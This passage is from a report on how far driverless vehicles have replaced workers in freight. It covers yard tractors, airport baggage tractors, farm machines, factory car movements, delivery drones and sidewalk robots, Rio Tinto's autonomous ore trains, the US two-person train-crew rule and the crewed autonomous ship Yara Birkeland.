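2. The tractor backs under the trailer and hitches to it. Yard tractors can raise the plate that carries the front of the trailer, so nobody has to wind up the trailer's legs, as Krome (2026), in *The Stubby Truck You See At Warehouses Is Called A Yard Goat*, explains.
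3. A robotic arm on the tractor connects an air line to the trailer, whose parking brake stays on until air pressure releases it.
4. The tractor backs the trailer up to the dock, disconnects the line, unhitches and leaves for its next job.

Reversing is the hardest part of the driving. A trailer follows the tractor when pulled but tends to swing further and further off line when pushed. The load also varies from about 10,000 to 45,000 pounds, which changes how the trailer moves. Software from ISEE, a rival of Outrider, learns how each trailer behaves while pulling it towards the dock. The company claims to park on the first attempt more than 98 percent of the time, according to FreightWaves' *How private yards became autonomous trucking’s most promising frontier*. A failed attempt adds two or three minutes.

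Connecting the air line is harder still. Outrider says the fittings and their positions vary so much between trailers that it spent four years developing its arm. A reader's comment on FreightWaves' *Outrider puts the (robotic) arm to autonomous yard trucks* objected that the couplings are practically universal, with red connecting to red and blue to blue. Both can be right, because a person who knows the colours can connect almost any trailer, while an arm has to locate the fitting on each one in any light.

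ISEE offers three ways to make the connection. One is a robotic arm, which is still learning to handle different fittings and lighting at customers' sites. Another is a permanent attachment, which suits companies that own their trailers. The third is a magnetic adapter that gives every trailer the same connection point and takes about 30 seconds to attach or remove. The yard still needs a worker if someone has to do this for every trailer.

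People also have to clear debris from parking spaces and docks, close dock doors before a trailer leaves, and maintain the tractors, according to Automated Warehouse's *Outrider launches enterprise-class support for its autonomous yard trucks*. Outrider has remote specialists for problems the site's staff cannot solve. Warehouse workers still load and unload most trailers.

### From supervised moves to empty cabs

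Outrider has completed hundreds of thousands of "fully autonomous" trailer moves but had spent several years operating with human drivers and safety observers, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*. Like the miles Aurora's trucks drove with observers, these moves are weak evidence that the system can work alone.

Outrider's schedule has also slipped. The company planned a commercial launch for 2024, later promised driverless tractors to selected customers in the second half of 2025, and then set its commercial rollout for 2026. In October 2026 it signed a five-year agreement with the yard operator YMX to run its system on YMX's electric tractors, starting this year. In *Autonomous Orange*, Borrás (2026) still calls this a pilot.

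ISEE seems to be further along. In February 2024, it announced its first commercial fleet, at a large customer's yard in Texas. It now has more than 20 autonomous tractors at customers' sites, or about 0.04 percent of the American total that Smith gives. When it announced a partnership with the tractor maker TICO, ISEE claimed hundreds of thousands of autonomous moves. But Truck News' *ISEE and Tico automating yard trailer movements* reports only thousands of moves without a driver, so most of the autonomous moves probably had someone on board.

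Nearly all these figures come from the two companies. Smith says customers have cut operating costs by up to half and that one person can do the work of more than ten drivers. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and wood-products company that Outrider names as an early user, confirmed only that it had taken part in a pilot. Outside firms have reviewed Outrider's safety process and ISEE's safety case. The reviews show that the companies planned carefully for failures, but they can't measure how often the machines fail in a busy yard.

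### Why coupling matters more than driving

A short manual job can keep a person on site even if the tractor drives perfectly. Suppose that a yard has ten driverless tractors, each making four moves an hour, and that someone spends a minute connecting the air line and another minute disconnecting it:

10 tractors × 4 moves × 2 minutes = 80 minutes of work per hour

The yard would need at least two people for this job alone. That is far fewer than ten drivers, but further improvements to the driving would not reduce the number.

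If a robotic arm took over and failed 5 percent of the time, people would have to handle four of the 80 connections and disconnections each hour. That would take only a few minutes, but somebody would have to be nearby on every shift. If the arm failed once in a thousand attempts, the yard would need help about once every 12 hours. A worker from the loading dock could come out and fix the problem, so the yard would need no staff of its own as long as the warehouse next door still had some.

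Refilling and clearing blockages work the same way. A fallen pallet takes a minute to remove, but it can stop a tractor indefinitely if nobody is there. Outrider's automatic charging removes one of these jobs. A vehicle that drives well can also get past a blockage if there is room to go round it.

In Marysville, Ohio, two electric trucks without cabs, built by the Swedish company Einride, carry freight between warehouses on private property and local public roads. A remote operator monitors each truck, according to The Trucker's *Einride and EASE Logistics now live with driverless EVs*. If each operator watches only one truck, the service saves very little labour, because it has only moved the drivers to an office.

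### Baggage tractors at Changi

Singapore's Changi Airport began using two driverless tractors in January 2026 to carry passengers' bags between Terminals 1 and 4. They have no safety driver on board. An operator in a control centre monitors them through alerts and can step in, according to Particle.news' *Changi Airport Rolls Out First Fully Driverless Baggage Tractors in Live Operations*. One operator could therefore oversee several tractors, although with only two in service, the limit for now is two.

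Changi Airport first spent nearly a year on trials, in which tractors from the Chinese company UISEE made more than 5,000 test trips, according to Airport World. That is about 14 trips a day. The airport also painted zones for the tractors on the ground and labelled each vehicle, according to Batam News Asia's *Changi Airport rolls out fully driverless tractors for baggage operations* (2026).

This preparation costs little compared with rebuilding a port terminal, but it took a long time for two tractors on one route. The airport planned to add six tractors on another route later in 2026 and to have 24 by 2027, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Singapore’s Changi Airport deploys driverless tractors for airside baggage transport*. If it meets that schedule, most of the first year's work must have carried over to the later routes.

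The tractors automate the drive between terminals, but the bags still have to be loaded and unloaded. Some drivers have moved into new jobs, and *Opening Address by Mr Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport* gives the example of Ramesh Kumar Lachimpadi, a baggage-tractor driver who retrained over several months as a remote vehicle operator. Not every driver can make that move, because a fleet of 24 tractors will need far fewer remote operators than it would need drivers.

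Most public information about the service comes from the airport and the government, which both want it to succeed. Singapore's civil aviation authority also helped pay for it. More than 5,000 test trips is a respectable trial, but a record of how often the remote operator had to step in would be more informative.

### Farm machines and the failure of Monarch

Farms seem well suited to driverless vehicles because fields have few people and no traffic, though nobody is nearby to help when a machine stops.

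Refilling is a good example. Suppose that a driverless sprayer carries 4,000 litres, applies 150 litres per hectare and covers 25 hectares an hour:

4,000 litres ÷ 150 litres per hectare ≈ 27 hectares

27 hectares ÷ 25 hectares per hour ≈ 1.1 hours

Someone has to bring a driverless sprayer water and chemicals about once an hour. If each refill takes 15 minutes, one person could serve about four sprayers, as long as the sprayers are close together and don't run out at the same time. A farmer with one sprayer can do other jobs between refills but has to stay nearby. Grain carts have the opposite problem, because they fill up and have to be unloaded.

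Monarch, a Californian company, sold an electric tractor that could work with or without a driver. The tractor sent an alert when its battery was low or when something it could not identify blocked its path, and it stopped spraying if its cameras detected a person, according to *Cheers to AI*, a blog post by NVIDIA, which supplied the tractor's chips. These precautions are sensible, but someone still had to go out to the tractor after either alert.

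Monarch was valued at more than $500 million by 2024, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Electric tractor startup Monarch closes doors, selling off technology*. It laid off staff twice that year and had shut down by April 2026. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer that had paid more than $770,000 for ten tractors, sued in November 2025, accusing Monarch of misrepresenting what the tractors could do by themselves. Duflock, a critic quoted in the Miami Herald, thought that waiting for a tractor to charge did not suit farm work. He had also heard that the tractor bumped into things because it did not stop fast enough.

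Monarch's co-founder, Praveen Penmetsa, blames the business model. He told AgFunderNews (*Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*) that the technology worked but building whole tractors was too ambitious in a changing economy. Three dealers have alleged in court that the tractors were defective. Both sides have money or reputation at stake, and Duflock's account of the collisions is second-hand.

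Caterpillar, which also makes driverless haul trucks, bought Monarch's technology, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Caterpillar acquires Monarch Tractor* (2026). This suggests the technology had some value, though an industry consultant quoted there presumes the price was low. Monarch's failure is only weak evidence against driverless farming, because the company was also trying to establish a new brand and persuade farmers to switch to electric tractors. A large maker that adds automation to tractors farmers already buy would avoid both problems, but it would still have to deal with refilling and blocked paths.

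### Cars that drive themselves off the line

Among these sites, driverless operation is most routine in BMW's factories. At Dingolfing, in southern Germany, newly assembled cars drive themselves more than a kilometre from assembly, over a short test track, to the finishing area. BMW began this as a pilot in 2022 and has since made it part of normal production, according to BMW Group's *Automated driving in the factory*.

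Laser sensors along the route track each car and detect obstacles, and software in the plant sends the car commands to steer, accelerate and brake. The cars do not use their own sensors, and a project manager quoted in Motorway America's *BMW pilot project* calls the car "more or less blind". Most of the automated driving system is therefore in the building rather than in the car.

This arrangement suits a factory because every new car uses the route once and then leaves. BMW pays for the sensors once and can use them for thousands of cars without adding any equipment to them. Suppose that a plant builds 1,000 cars a day and each takes six minutes to cover the kilometre, at 10 km/h:

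1,000 cars × 6 minutes = 100 hours of driving per day

That is about 12 eight-hour shifts, plus the time drivers would spend getting back to the line. The job suits automation unusually well because it needs no coupling or refilling, and the car is the load. People still do much of the assembly and finishing around it.

Driverless vehicles that carry parts inside factories are a much older technology. Some have followed wires or magnetic strips in the floor for decades. As with delivery vans, a person or another machine still has to load and unload them.

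### Moving to a second site

| Operation | Vehicles | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrider and YMX, customers' yards | | Pilot |
| ISEE, customers' yards | More than 20 | Commercial use, some of it without drivers |
| Einride, Marysville | 2 | Daily service, with each truck monitored remotely |
| Changi, baggage | 2 | Live service, with a remote operator on call |
| Monarch, farms | 10 in one dealer's order | Company closed |
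| BMW, finished cars | New cars, one trip each | Routine, with nobody on board |

BMW's system works the best of these, but it is the hardest to bring to a new site because each plant needs its own sensors along the route. BMW has still extended it from Dingolfing to Leipzig, where about 90 percent of the cars built are due to use it, and planned to add Regensburg, Oxford and Debrecen, according to BMWBlog. BMW can reuse the software and safety work at each plant. A large carmaker can afford to install the sensors again, but a small warehouse probably could not.

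Yard tractors carry their sensors with them, so a company can drive one off a lorry at a new site. It still has to map the yard, connect the tractor to the warehouse's software and train the staff. None of these operators appears to have published what this costs, but some rough arithmetic shows why the number of vehicles matters. If preparing a site takes 130 working days in total:

130 days ÷ 50 haul trucks ≈ 3 days per truck

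130 days ÷ 3 yard tractors ≈ 43 days per tractor

A small site can therefore afford driverless vehicles only if the preparation is much shorter than at a mine. Leasing spares the customer a large purchase but does not shorten the preparation. In October 2026, ISEE (2026) announced a partnership with the fleet company Holman to convert customers' existing tractors or lease them converted ones.

Venti, which makes driverless trucks for moving containers around ports and other hubs, claims its trucks need no dedicated lanes or special infrastructure. The company says they have covered 500,000 miles and moved more than 340,000 containers (Truck News, *Venti autonomous trucks surpass 500,000 miles in logistics hubs*, 2026). It plans to have more than 100 trucks at eight American rail yards by 2027 (Guthrie, *Venti expands driverless logistics operations to major U.S. rail yards*, 2026). If the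 eighth yard takes nearly as long to prepare as the first, driverless vehicles will probably stay at large sites for some time.

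## Delivery drones and sidewalk robots

A drone base can spread the cost of preparing a site over a whole town. Each of Amazon's bases covers about 175 square miles, according to Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*. But a drone can't carry much. Amazon's limit is 5 pounds (2.3 kg), and Wing, Alphabet's drone company, has the same limit, according to Holt (2026), in *Wing and Walmart are bringing drone deliveries to Denver and Seattle*. Sidewalk robots hold a little more. A Starship robot holds about three bags of shopping, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*.

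### Totals and current rates

| Service | Deliveries since launch | Recent pace | Vehicles or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline (air) | over 2.5 million, July 2026 | one every 20 seconds | four continents |
| Wing (air) | over 1 million, August 2026 | about 1,600 a day (estimate) | nearly 20 US markets, some still to open |
| Amazon Prime Air (air) | no total | "thousands" a day | 11 US sites, one in England |
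| Starship (ground) | over 10 million, June 2026 | about 4,000 a day (estimate) | over 3,000 robots, eight countries |
| Serve (ground) | nearly 2 million, June 2026 | no figure | 812 robots out on an average day |

Zipline began in Rwanda in 2016 and delivers blood, vaccines and medicines there. About 70 percent of its flights are now in the United States, according to Zipline (2026). It makes a delivery every 20 seconds, or about 4,300 a day, according to Logistics Update Africa's *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* (2026). In November, the company said it had made over a million deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth that year, according to The Rio Times' *Zipline Value Nearly Triples to US$21.5B* (2026). Zipline (2026) gave a total of two million in January, so the total must have reached about three million by November, which is consistent with a delivery every 20 seconds.

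Zipline (2026) also reports delivering more than 20 million items. That is about eight per delivery, so a company that counts items can look much larger than one that counts flights.

The estimate for Wing comes from two of its delivery totals, over 750,000 in March (The Daily Upside's *Alphabet’s Drone Delivery Biz Spreads Its Wings*) and over a million in August (Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal* (2026)). Walmart's total passed a million in May, but it includes flights by Wing and Zipline, so adding it to those companies' totals would count many deliveries twice. Walmart made 40 percent of its deliveries in a single quarter (Walmart, 2026). Across its 66 stores with drones, that averages about 68 deliveries per store per day.

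The number of people who could order is an even weaker measure of use. Wing and Walmart's drone delivery is reportedly available to more than 3 million customers (Compton, 2026, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*), with a target of 40 million by 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Wing And Walmart Bring Drone Delivery To Memphis*).

Amazon's head of drones told staff in March that he expected a million deliveries in 2026. Amazon has aimed for 500 million packages a year by 2029, which would require a 500-fold increase in three years.

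The table leaves out Meituan, which also delivers by drone, and Coco, an American maker of sidewalk robots, because no comparable late-2026 count was available for either. Coco's main argument to investors is lower cost. In *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Asplund relays a claim that robots can make delivery ten times cheaper.

### One drone delivery

When someone orders cold medicine by drone, a shop or warehouse worker takes it off the shelf, packs it and loads it onto the drone, which then flies the route by itself. Amazon's drones need no human help to avoid other aircraft or check whether the drop area is clear, according to AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026).

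Wing's drones hover and lower the package on a line, and Zipline's newer aircraft lower a small container on a cable. Amazon's drones descend to a few metres above the ground and drop the package. The customer collects it from the garden, so nobody has to be paid to carry it to the door. Wing's drones and Zipline's newer ones recharge on pads or docks, but staff at Zipline's older African bases fit a fresh battery before each launch.

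Remote staff watch several aircraft at once. How much labour this takes depends on how many drones are in the air. Suppose that a suburban service makes a delivery every 20 seconds, that each drone flies for six minutes in all, and that packing an order takes three minutes:

6 minutes ÷ 20 seconds = 18 drones in the air

3 minutes ÷ 20 seconds = 9 people packing

With one supervisor per drone, the service would need twice as many supervisors as packers. If each supervisor oversaw ten drones, it would need two supervisors, and raising that to 20 drones each would save only one more person. Almost all the remaining labour would then be in the shop and in maintaining the drones.

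### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Ordinary American rules for small commercial drones require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and to fly only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has granted delivery companies exceptions case by case, so the number of aircraft one person may supervise depends on the company's FAA approval.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would replace these exemptions with general standards for operators and for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). Because the standards are based on performance, the number of drones per supervisor should depend on what a company can show its system handles safely.

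The most disputed part of the proposal is the right of way. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, is taking off or landing, or is in busy airspace or over the most densely populated areas. So the pilot of a small plane without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that is hard to see. Many commenters expected confusion. The drone companies' best answer is that a transmitter solves the problem, but aircraft owners would have to buy it.

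Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final Part 108 rule. As the deadline approached, the White House office that reviews regulations still had the rule, which it had held since 10 July (AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A government shutdown and a second round of comments had already delayed it. A senior transport official said in July that the department also wanted to avoid tying the rule to one technology, but that the final version would be close to the proposal (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

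### Crashes and suspensions

Amazon's drone crashes are the best documented. In December 2024, two of its drones crashed at a test site in Oregon because of a software fault linked to light rain. Amazon then paused deliveries in Texas and Arizona to change the software, though it denied that the crashes were the main reason, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*.

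In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona, and the company suspended service in the area. A month later, a drone leaving a house in Waco, Texas, got caught in a cable, cut through it and had to land, according to SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026). BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports that another Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, a few weeks after deliveries began there. Amazon was still looking for the cause at the time.

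Cranes are temporary, like the road works that caused problems for Waymo, and cables are thin and hard to detect. A drone can avoid most of these obstacles by flying high, but it has to descend among them at every delivery.

Regulators in England and America have responded differently to Amazon's delivery drones. Amazon's only English site may make no more than 100 deliveries a day. It is also under investigation after a crash, and its permit is up for renewal in December (Popa, 2026, *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*). American regulators have let Amazon keep expanding while they investigate a crash in Michigan (Aviation Week, 2026, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

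Zipline claims to have flown 135 million miles without a safety incident, but the claim depends on what counts as an incident. If only crashes that injure someone count, most of Amazon's crashes would not count either. In the Arizona crash, for example, medical staff checked one person for smoke inhalation, but nobody was reported hurt.

### One sidewalk-robot delivery

A restaurant worker carries the order outside, puts it in the robot and shuts the lid. The robot drives along the sidewalk at up to 6 km/h, and the customer unlocks it when it arrives.

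Crossing the road is the hardest part of a sidewalk robot's trip. In Starship's early years, its robots could cross without help only half the time, and the company had 100 remote operators, according to MIT Technology Review. Starship now says its robots make more than 125,000 crossings a day with nobody actively watching, but neither Starship nor Serve discloses how often a remote worker has to help (Jaimin (2026), in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*). If 1 percent of those crossings needed help, that would mean more than 1,250 requests a day. If a robot fails in the middle of a street, a simple back-up computer gets it to the other side.

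Other problems are harder to plan for. A Serve robot in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat, according to Fortune (2025). In Finland, Starship's robots get stuck in snowdrifts so often that a supermarket director has asked passers-by not to hurt themselves lifting them out. A robot weighing 35 kg is also light enough to steal. Its cameras and location signal make it difficult for a thief to keep, but an employee still has to retrieve it.

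People have traditionally plugged in sidewalk robots and wiped them down at night. Starship paid students to do this on some American campuses. Its newest robots charge wirelessly, and they can leave some of its depots in the morning with no staff present.

### Why Starship's robots are not everywhere

Lee, who expects AI to depend on people for decades, uses Starship to show how slowly a working robot can spread. Starship had 2,000 robots when he visited George Mason University and has a little over 3,000 now. In the debate with Cotra, he said the visit was six years earlier, but his article about what seems to be the same visit, Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*, describes events of 2022, so the gap is probably closer to four years.

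In the article, Lee expected many more campuses to have robots within a couple of years, and wide use elsewhere within a decade or two. Starship did reach more than 60 American campuses, but King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that the company decided in 2026 to leave them and move the 1,200 robots there to cities. The period Lee gave for wide use elsewhere still has years left.

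Lee suggested that repairs, human labour and thin margins had held Starship back (Cotra and Lee). The best evidence on labour comes from Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*. Starship had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 in 2025. Their yearly distance grew from 116,000 to 5.2 million kilometres, while interventions per kilometre fell by seven-eighths:

5.2 million km ÷ 116,000 km ≈ 45 times the distance

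45 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.6 times as many interventions

Total human help therefore grew, even though each robot needed about 70 percent less of it. Labour still limits growth, but much less than in 2018.

There is less evidence on repairs. The average Starship robot drove about 6 km a day in 2025, up from 2.5 km in 2018, which suggests that it breaks down less often. Serve has cut what it pays outside firms to deploy its robots by 75 percent and trimmed maintenance spending, according to finanzen.at's *Serve Robotics* (2026). Savings that large support Lee's view that these costs were once a serious burden, but they also suggest that the burden is shrinking.

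Thin margins look like the best explanation. Starship Technologies (2026) claims that a robot saves $3 to $4 per delivery, but Starship has not yet met its target of less than £1 per delivery. Serve's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.8 million, according to Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Divided among the 812 robots that Serve had out on an average day earlier in the year:

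$2.8 million ÷ 92 days ÷ 812 robots ≈ $37 per robot per day

The figure for deliveries alone is lower, because Serve also earns money from advertising and software. It has to pay for the robot, its repairs, the depot and the remote staff out of this revenue. Serve says its fleet margin has improved by more than 100 percentage points, so the margin must have been negative before.

A shortage of orders may be the underlying problem. Starship's total rose from about 4 million deliveries in 2022 to 10 million in June 2026. With an average of roughly 2,400 robots:

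6 million deliveries ÷ 4 years ÷ 365 days ÷ 2,400 robots ≈ 1.7 deliveries per robot per day

A trip takes under half an hour, so the average robot spends most of the day waiting. Some of this waiting was unavoidable on campuses, which empty in the summer. But Serve's daily deliveries tripled as it expanded its work with the food-delivery apps DoorDash and Grubhub, which suggests its robots had time to spare. More orders would spread the fixed costs over more deliveries, so Lee's obstacle could shrink without any improvement in the robots.

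### A year of drone deliveries and one truck

To compare drones with ordinary freight, take Zipline's pace of 4,300 deliveries a day and assume generously that every package weighs 5 pounds:

4,300 deliveries × 365 days × 2.3 kg ≈ 3,600 tonnes a year

A single American truck that carries one 20-tonne load each working day moves more:

20 tonnes × 250 days = 5,000 tonnes a year

One of the 300-tonne haul trucks at Greater Nammuldi could move the drones' yearly total in 12 trips.

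The gap is wider when distance is included. If the truck goes from Dallas to Houston each time and the drones fly 5 km to a customer, the truck does about 100 times as much work in tonne-kilometres. Zipline's African routes are much longer, and its drones have averaged 54 miles round-trip per delivery. Even at that distance, the truck does about 12 times as much work.

Zipline and Uber are aiming for a million deliveries a day by 2029. At 5 pounds each, that would be about 830,000 tonnes a year, roughly what 170 such trucks carry in that time. Drones could therefore make a noticeable share of America's 5.5 billion yearly deliveries while barely changing the weight of freight that people move by road.

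Industry mostly needs heavy goods. A server rack weighs as much as 700 to 800 full drone loads, and sending it in pieces that small would mean rebuilding it at the other end. Copper, fuel and concrete are even harder to deliver by drone. Larger unmanned aircraft could carry more, but they need runways and ground crews.

Light delivery can still matter to industry when a broken small part stops a large machine. A drone could bring a sensor or a fuse to a mine or data centre within minutes, much as Zipline brings blood to hospitals, but a person would still have to install the part. Finished chips are also light enough to fly by drone, and 5 pounds of them could be worth a great deal, but suburban delivery drones don't have the range to carry them across the Pacific.

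## Smaller crews on freight trains, coastal ships and cargo aircraft

Trains, ships and large aircraft carry goods that are too heavy or must travel too far for a drone, and they already need very few people. A truck driver moves about 20 tonnes, while the two-person crew of an American coal train can move more than 10,000. A count of driverless vehicles would not show this, so crew per vehicle and tonnes per crew member are better measures here.

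### Tonnes per crew member

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the end of the 1990s, according to METRO Magazine. The engineer drives, and the conductor looks after the rest of the train. A coal train might carry 11,000 tonnes in 110 wagons. A coastal cargo ship might carry 4,000 tonnes with a crew of eight, and a large freighter aircraft about 100 tonnes with two pilots.

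Companies are trying to run two smaller vehicles with nobody on board. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* has a deadweight of 3,200 tonnes, according to Infomarine's *Yara Birkeland, world’s 1st fully electric autonomous containership, marks 3 years*. The Cessna Caravan, a propeller plane that often flies cargo with a single pilot, can carry 1.6 tonnes, according to DroneXL (2025).

| Vehicle | Tonnes | People on board | Tonnes per person | Assumed speed (km/h) | Tonne-km per person per hour |
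|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 20 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| US coal train | 11,000 | 2 | 5,500 | 40 | 220,000 |
| Coastal ship | 4,000 | 8 | 500 | 20 | 10,000 |
| *Yara Birkeland* | 3,200 | 3 | about 1,070 | 20 | about 21,000 |
| Large freighter aircraft | 100 | 2 | 50 | 850 | about 42,000 |
| Cessna Caravan | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 300 | about 500 |

The last column accounts for speed, which makes aircraft look much better. It understates what ships' crews achieve per hour of work, because seafarers live on board and only some are on duty at a time. It also makes long-haul aircraft look more productive than they are, because they carry extra pilots so that some can rest.

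These differences affect how much a company gains by removing its crew. If a truck driver and a train's crew member each cost $50 an hour:

$50 ÷ 1,800 tonne-km ≈ 2.8 cents per tonne-kilometre by truck

$50 ÷ 220,000 tonne-km ≈ 0.02 cents per tonne-kilometre by train

A trucking company could therefore gain over a hundred times as much per tonne-kilometre by automating as a railway could. But railways have another reason to automate, which is that a train has to stop whenever its driver's shift ends.

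### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs 2.4 km ore trains with nobody on board in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The railway has about 1,980 km of track and serves 18 mines, according to DWER (2026), the state's environmental regulator. Rio Tinto says the first driverless delivery, in July 2018, used three locomotives to haul about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 km.

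Shaun Robertson, a rail adviser at Rio Tinto, told Jackson of *Railway Gazette International* in 2019 how the system works. A driver prepares the train, connects it to the control centre, climbs down and turns on the automatic system with a switch outside the cab. A controller in Perth sets the route. The signalling system then sends the train a "movement authority", permission to run as far as a certain point, and computers control the acceleration and braking.

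If sensors detect an obstacle on a level crossing, the system shortens the movement authority so that the train stops before the crossing. Detectors also pick up faults that a driver would otherwise have to deal with. The system stops the train if a part is dragging under a wagon, and limits it to 40 km/h until the next stopping point if an axle bearing overheats. After a collision, a controller can watch the locomotive's video before deciding whether the train may continue.

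Rio Tinto began studying driverless trains seriously in 2006, and the full system was working by June 2019. Rio Tinto says the programme cost $940 million. By February 2019, 51 of the company's 57 trainsets ran without drivers, and the other six were too near the end of their lives to be worth converting.

Drivers used to change over about three times per journey, which added more than an hour. The longest round trip, about 1,000 km, took around 36 hours in 2019. If AutoHaul saved an hour in each direction:

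2 hours ÷ 38 hours ≈ 5 percent

The trains also became more punctual. On one section that takes about 25 minutes, drivers' times varied by about five minutes either way, while the automatic trains vary by 30 seconds. This helps on single track, where trains going in opposite directions have to meet at passing loops. Drivers also travel less far by road to reach their trains. Rio Tinto had been moving them 1.5 million km a year.

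A rough estimate of the labour saved is possible from the working pattern in a job advertisement, Rio Tinto's *Future of Rail*, which alternates four days or nights of work with four days off. With 12-hour shifts, each post needs four people:

51 trainsets × 4 drivers = 204 drivers

This assumes every trainset is always moving with one driver, so the true number may be lower. For comparison, *Union withdraws industrial action at BHP’s Pilbara iron ore operations* reports that around 400 train drivers at the neighbouring mining company BHP planned industrial action.

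Rio Tinto still employs drivers. In 2019, they ran trains in ports and coastal yards, took them through the loading stations at two mines and drove the extra locomotives that push trains up steep slopes. The job advertisement also lists shunting, taking trains to the machines that empty the wagons, and replacing brake shoes. Some former drivers joined rapid-response teams, which go out to stopped trains, make small repairs and, if necessary, drive the trains back.

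Many other people maintain the railway. Staff at the Seven Mile yard look after more than 13,000 ore wagons, according to Rio Tinto, and a contractor builds new ones in Karratha. Track crews dig out worn ballast, the crushed stone under the rails. Engineers from Monash University help plan maintenance by analysing data from wagons fitted with sensors, and they work on rail welding, according to the university's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research*.

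### Derailments and a rescue that went wrong

AutoHaul's accidents have damaged a lot of equipment, but none of those described here injured anyone. About 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*. Another 38 derailed in February 2024, according to Shaw (2024) in *Rio Tinto’s autonomous train derails in Western Australia*.

Three months later, a train sent to recover a broken-down train about 80 km from Karratha ran into it. The Mining and Energy Union claims that someone had sent an override command to the wrong train, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). Rio Tinto suspended the override procedure while it investigated, but said it was confident that AutoHaul and its signalling were safe.

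Rio Tinto said nobody was in the immediate vicinity. According to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, the union said five people were working on stationary equipment further down the line and had to get clear after a mayday call. Both statements could be true, because someone at the far end of such a train might be more than 2 km from the impact.

If the union is right about the override, the weak point was the handover between manual and automatic control. Rio Tinto could reasonably answer that a human driver can also hit a stationary train. Outsiders would need accident rates per kilometre from before and after AutoHaul was introduced to judge whether it is safer overall. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* reports 4.5 million driverless kilometres in total, but that figure seems to predate these accidents.

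### The American two-person rule

U.S. law normally requires two people on board a freight train. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued the rule in 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld it on 11 August 2026. A railway may use a one-person crew only if that would be at least as safe and the FRA grants special approval after hearing from the public. First Coast Railroad has applied for approval, and the public had until 14 May 2026 to comment, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

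Two railway associations and six railways had argued that the rule was arbitrary and exceeded the FRA's powers. Two of the three judges disagreed, writing that "none of the railroads' arguments have merit", according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the railways had also warned of a surge in labour costs. A surge is hard to believe for trains that already have two people on board, but the rule does stop railways from saving money by removing one of them.

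The strongest argument for a second crew member is that when a train stops unexpectedly, the conductor can walk back to find the fault and set handbrakes if the train might roll. Some American trains are more than three miles long, so reaching the last wagon on foot takes about an hour. A railway could instead send a mechanic by road, as Rio Tinto does, and the mechanic might reach the fault sooner than a conductor would. In remote country, though, the train could block a level crossing for hours before help came.

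The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews already run safely and that no substantial data support requiring two. Supporters of the requirement can answer that a good record on a small railway with short trains is weak evidence that one person can safely run a three-mile train. The two sides disagree largely about who should have to prove their case when the data are poor, and the FRA has put that burden on railways that want smaller crews.

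Neither party seems eager to drop the rule. The Biden administration issued it, and the engineers' union BLET gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending it in court. Even without the rule, many railways would have to renegotiate crew sizes with their unions.

The technical obstacles are also larger in the United States than in the Pilbara. Rio Tinto owns the mines, track and trains, and its trains pass over 42 public level crossings. The American network has roughly 200,000 level crossings, and many companies' trains share its tracks, including passenger trains. Fitting obstacle detectors at every crossing would be a huge job, although a company could begin with a single isolated line.

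Parallel Systems, a Californian company, is developing battery-powered rail vehicles that carry shipping containers without a locomotive and can travel alone or in groups instead of in long trains. With 30 tonnes of cargo and a crew of two, such a vehicle would move only 15 tonnes per crew member, less than a truck does, so the idea makes sense only with nobody on board. Cranes would still have to load the containers, and trucks would usually have to bring them to the railway.

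### Yara Birkeland's shrinking crew

*Yara Birkeland* carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn in southern Norway to the port of Brevik, about an hour away. Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplied its automation, announced in 2017 that the ship would operate fully autonomously in 2020. It entered commercial service in spring 2022 with five people on board.

The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. A year later it still had a crew of three to monitor it. Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the ship, attributed this to regulatory issues. Kongsberg expects to reduce the crew to two by moving the technician ashore.

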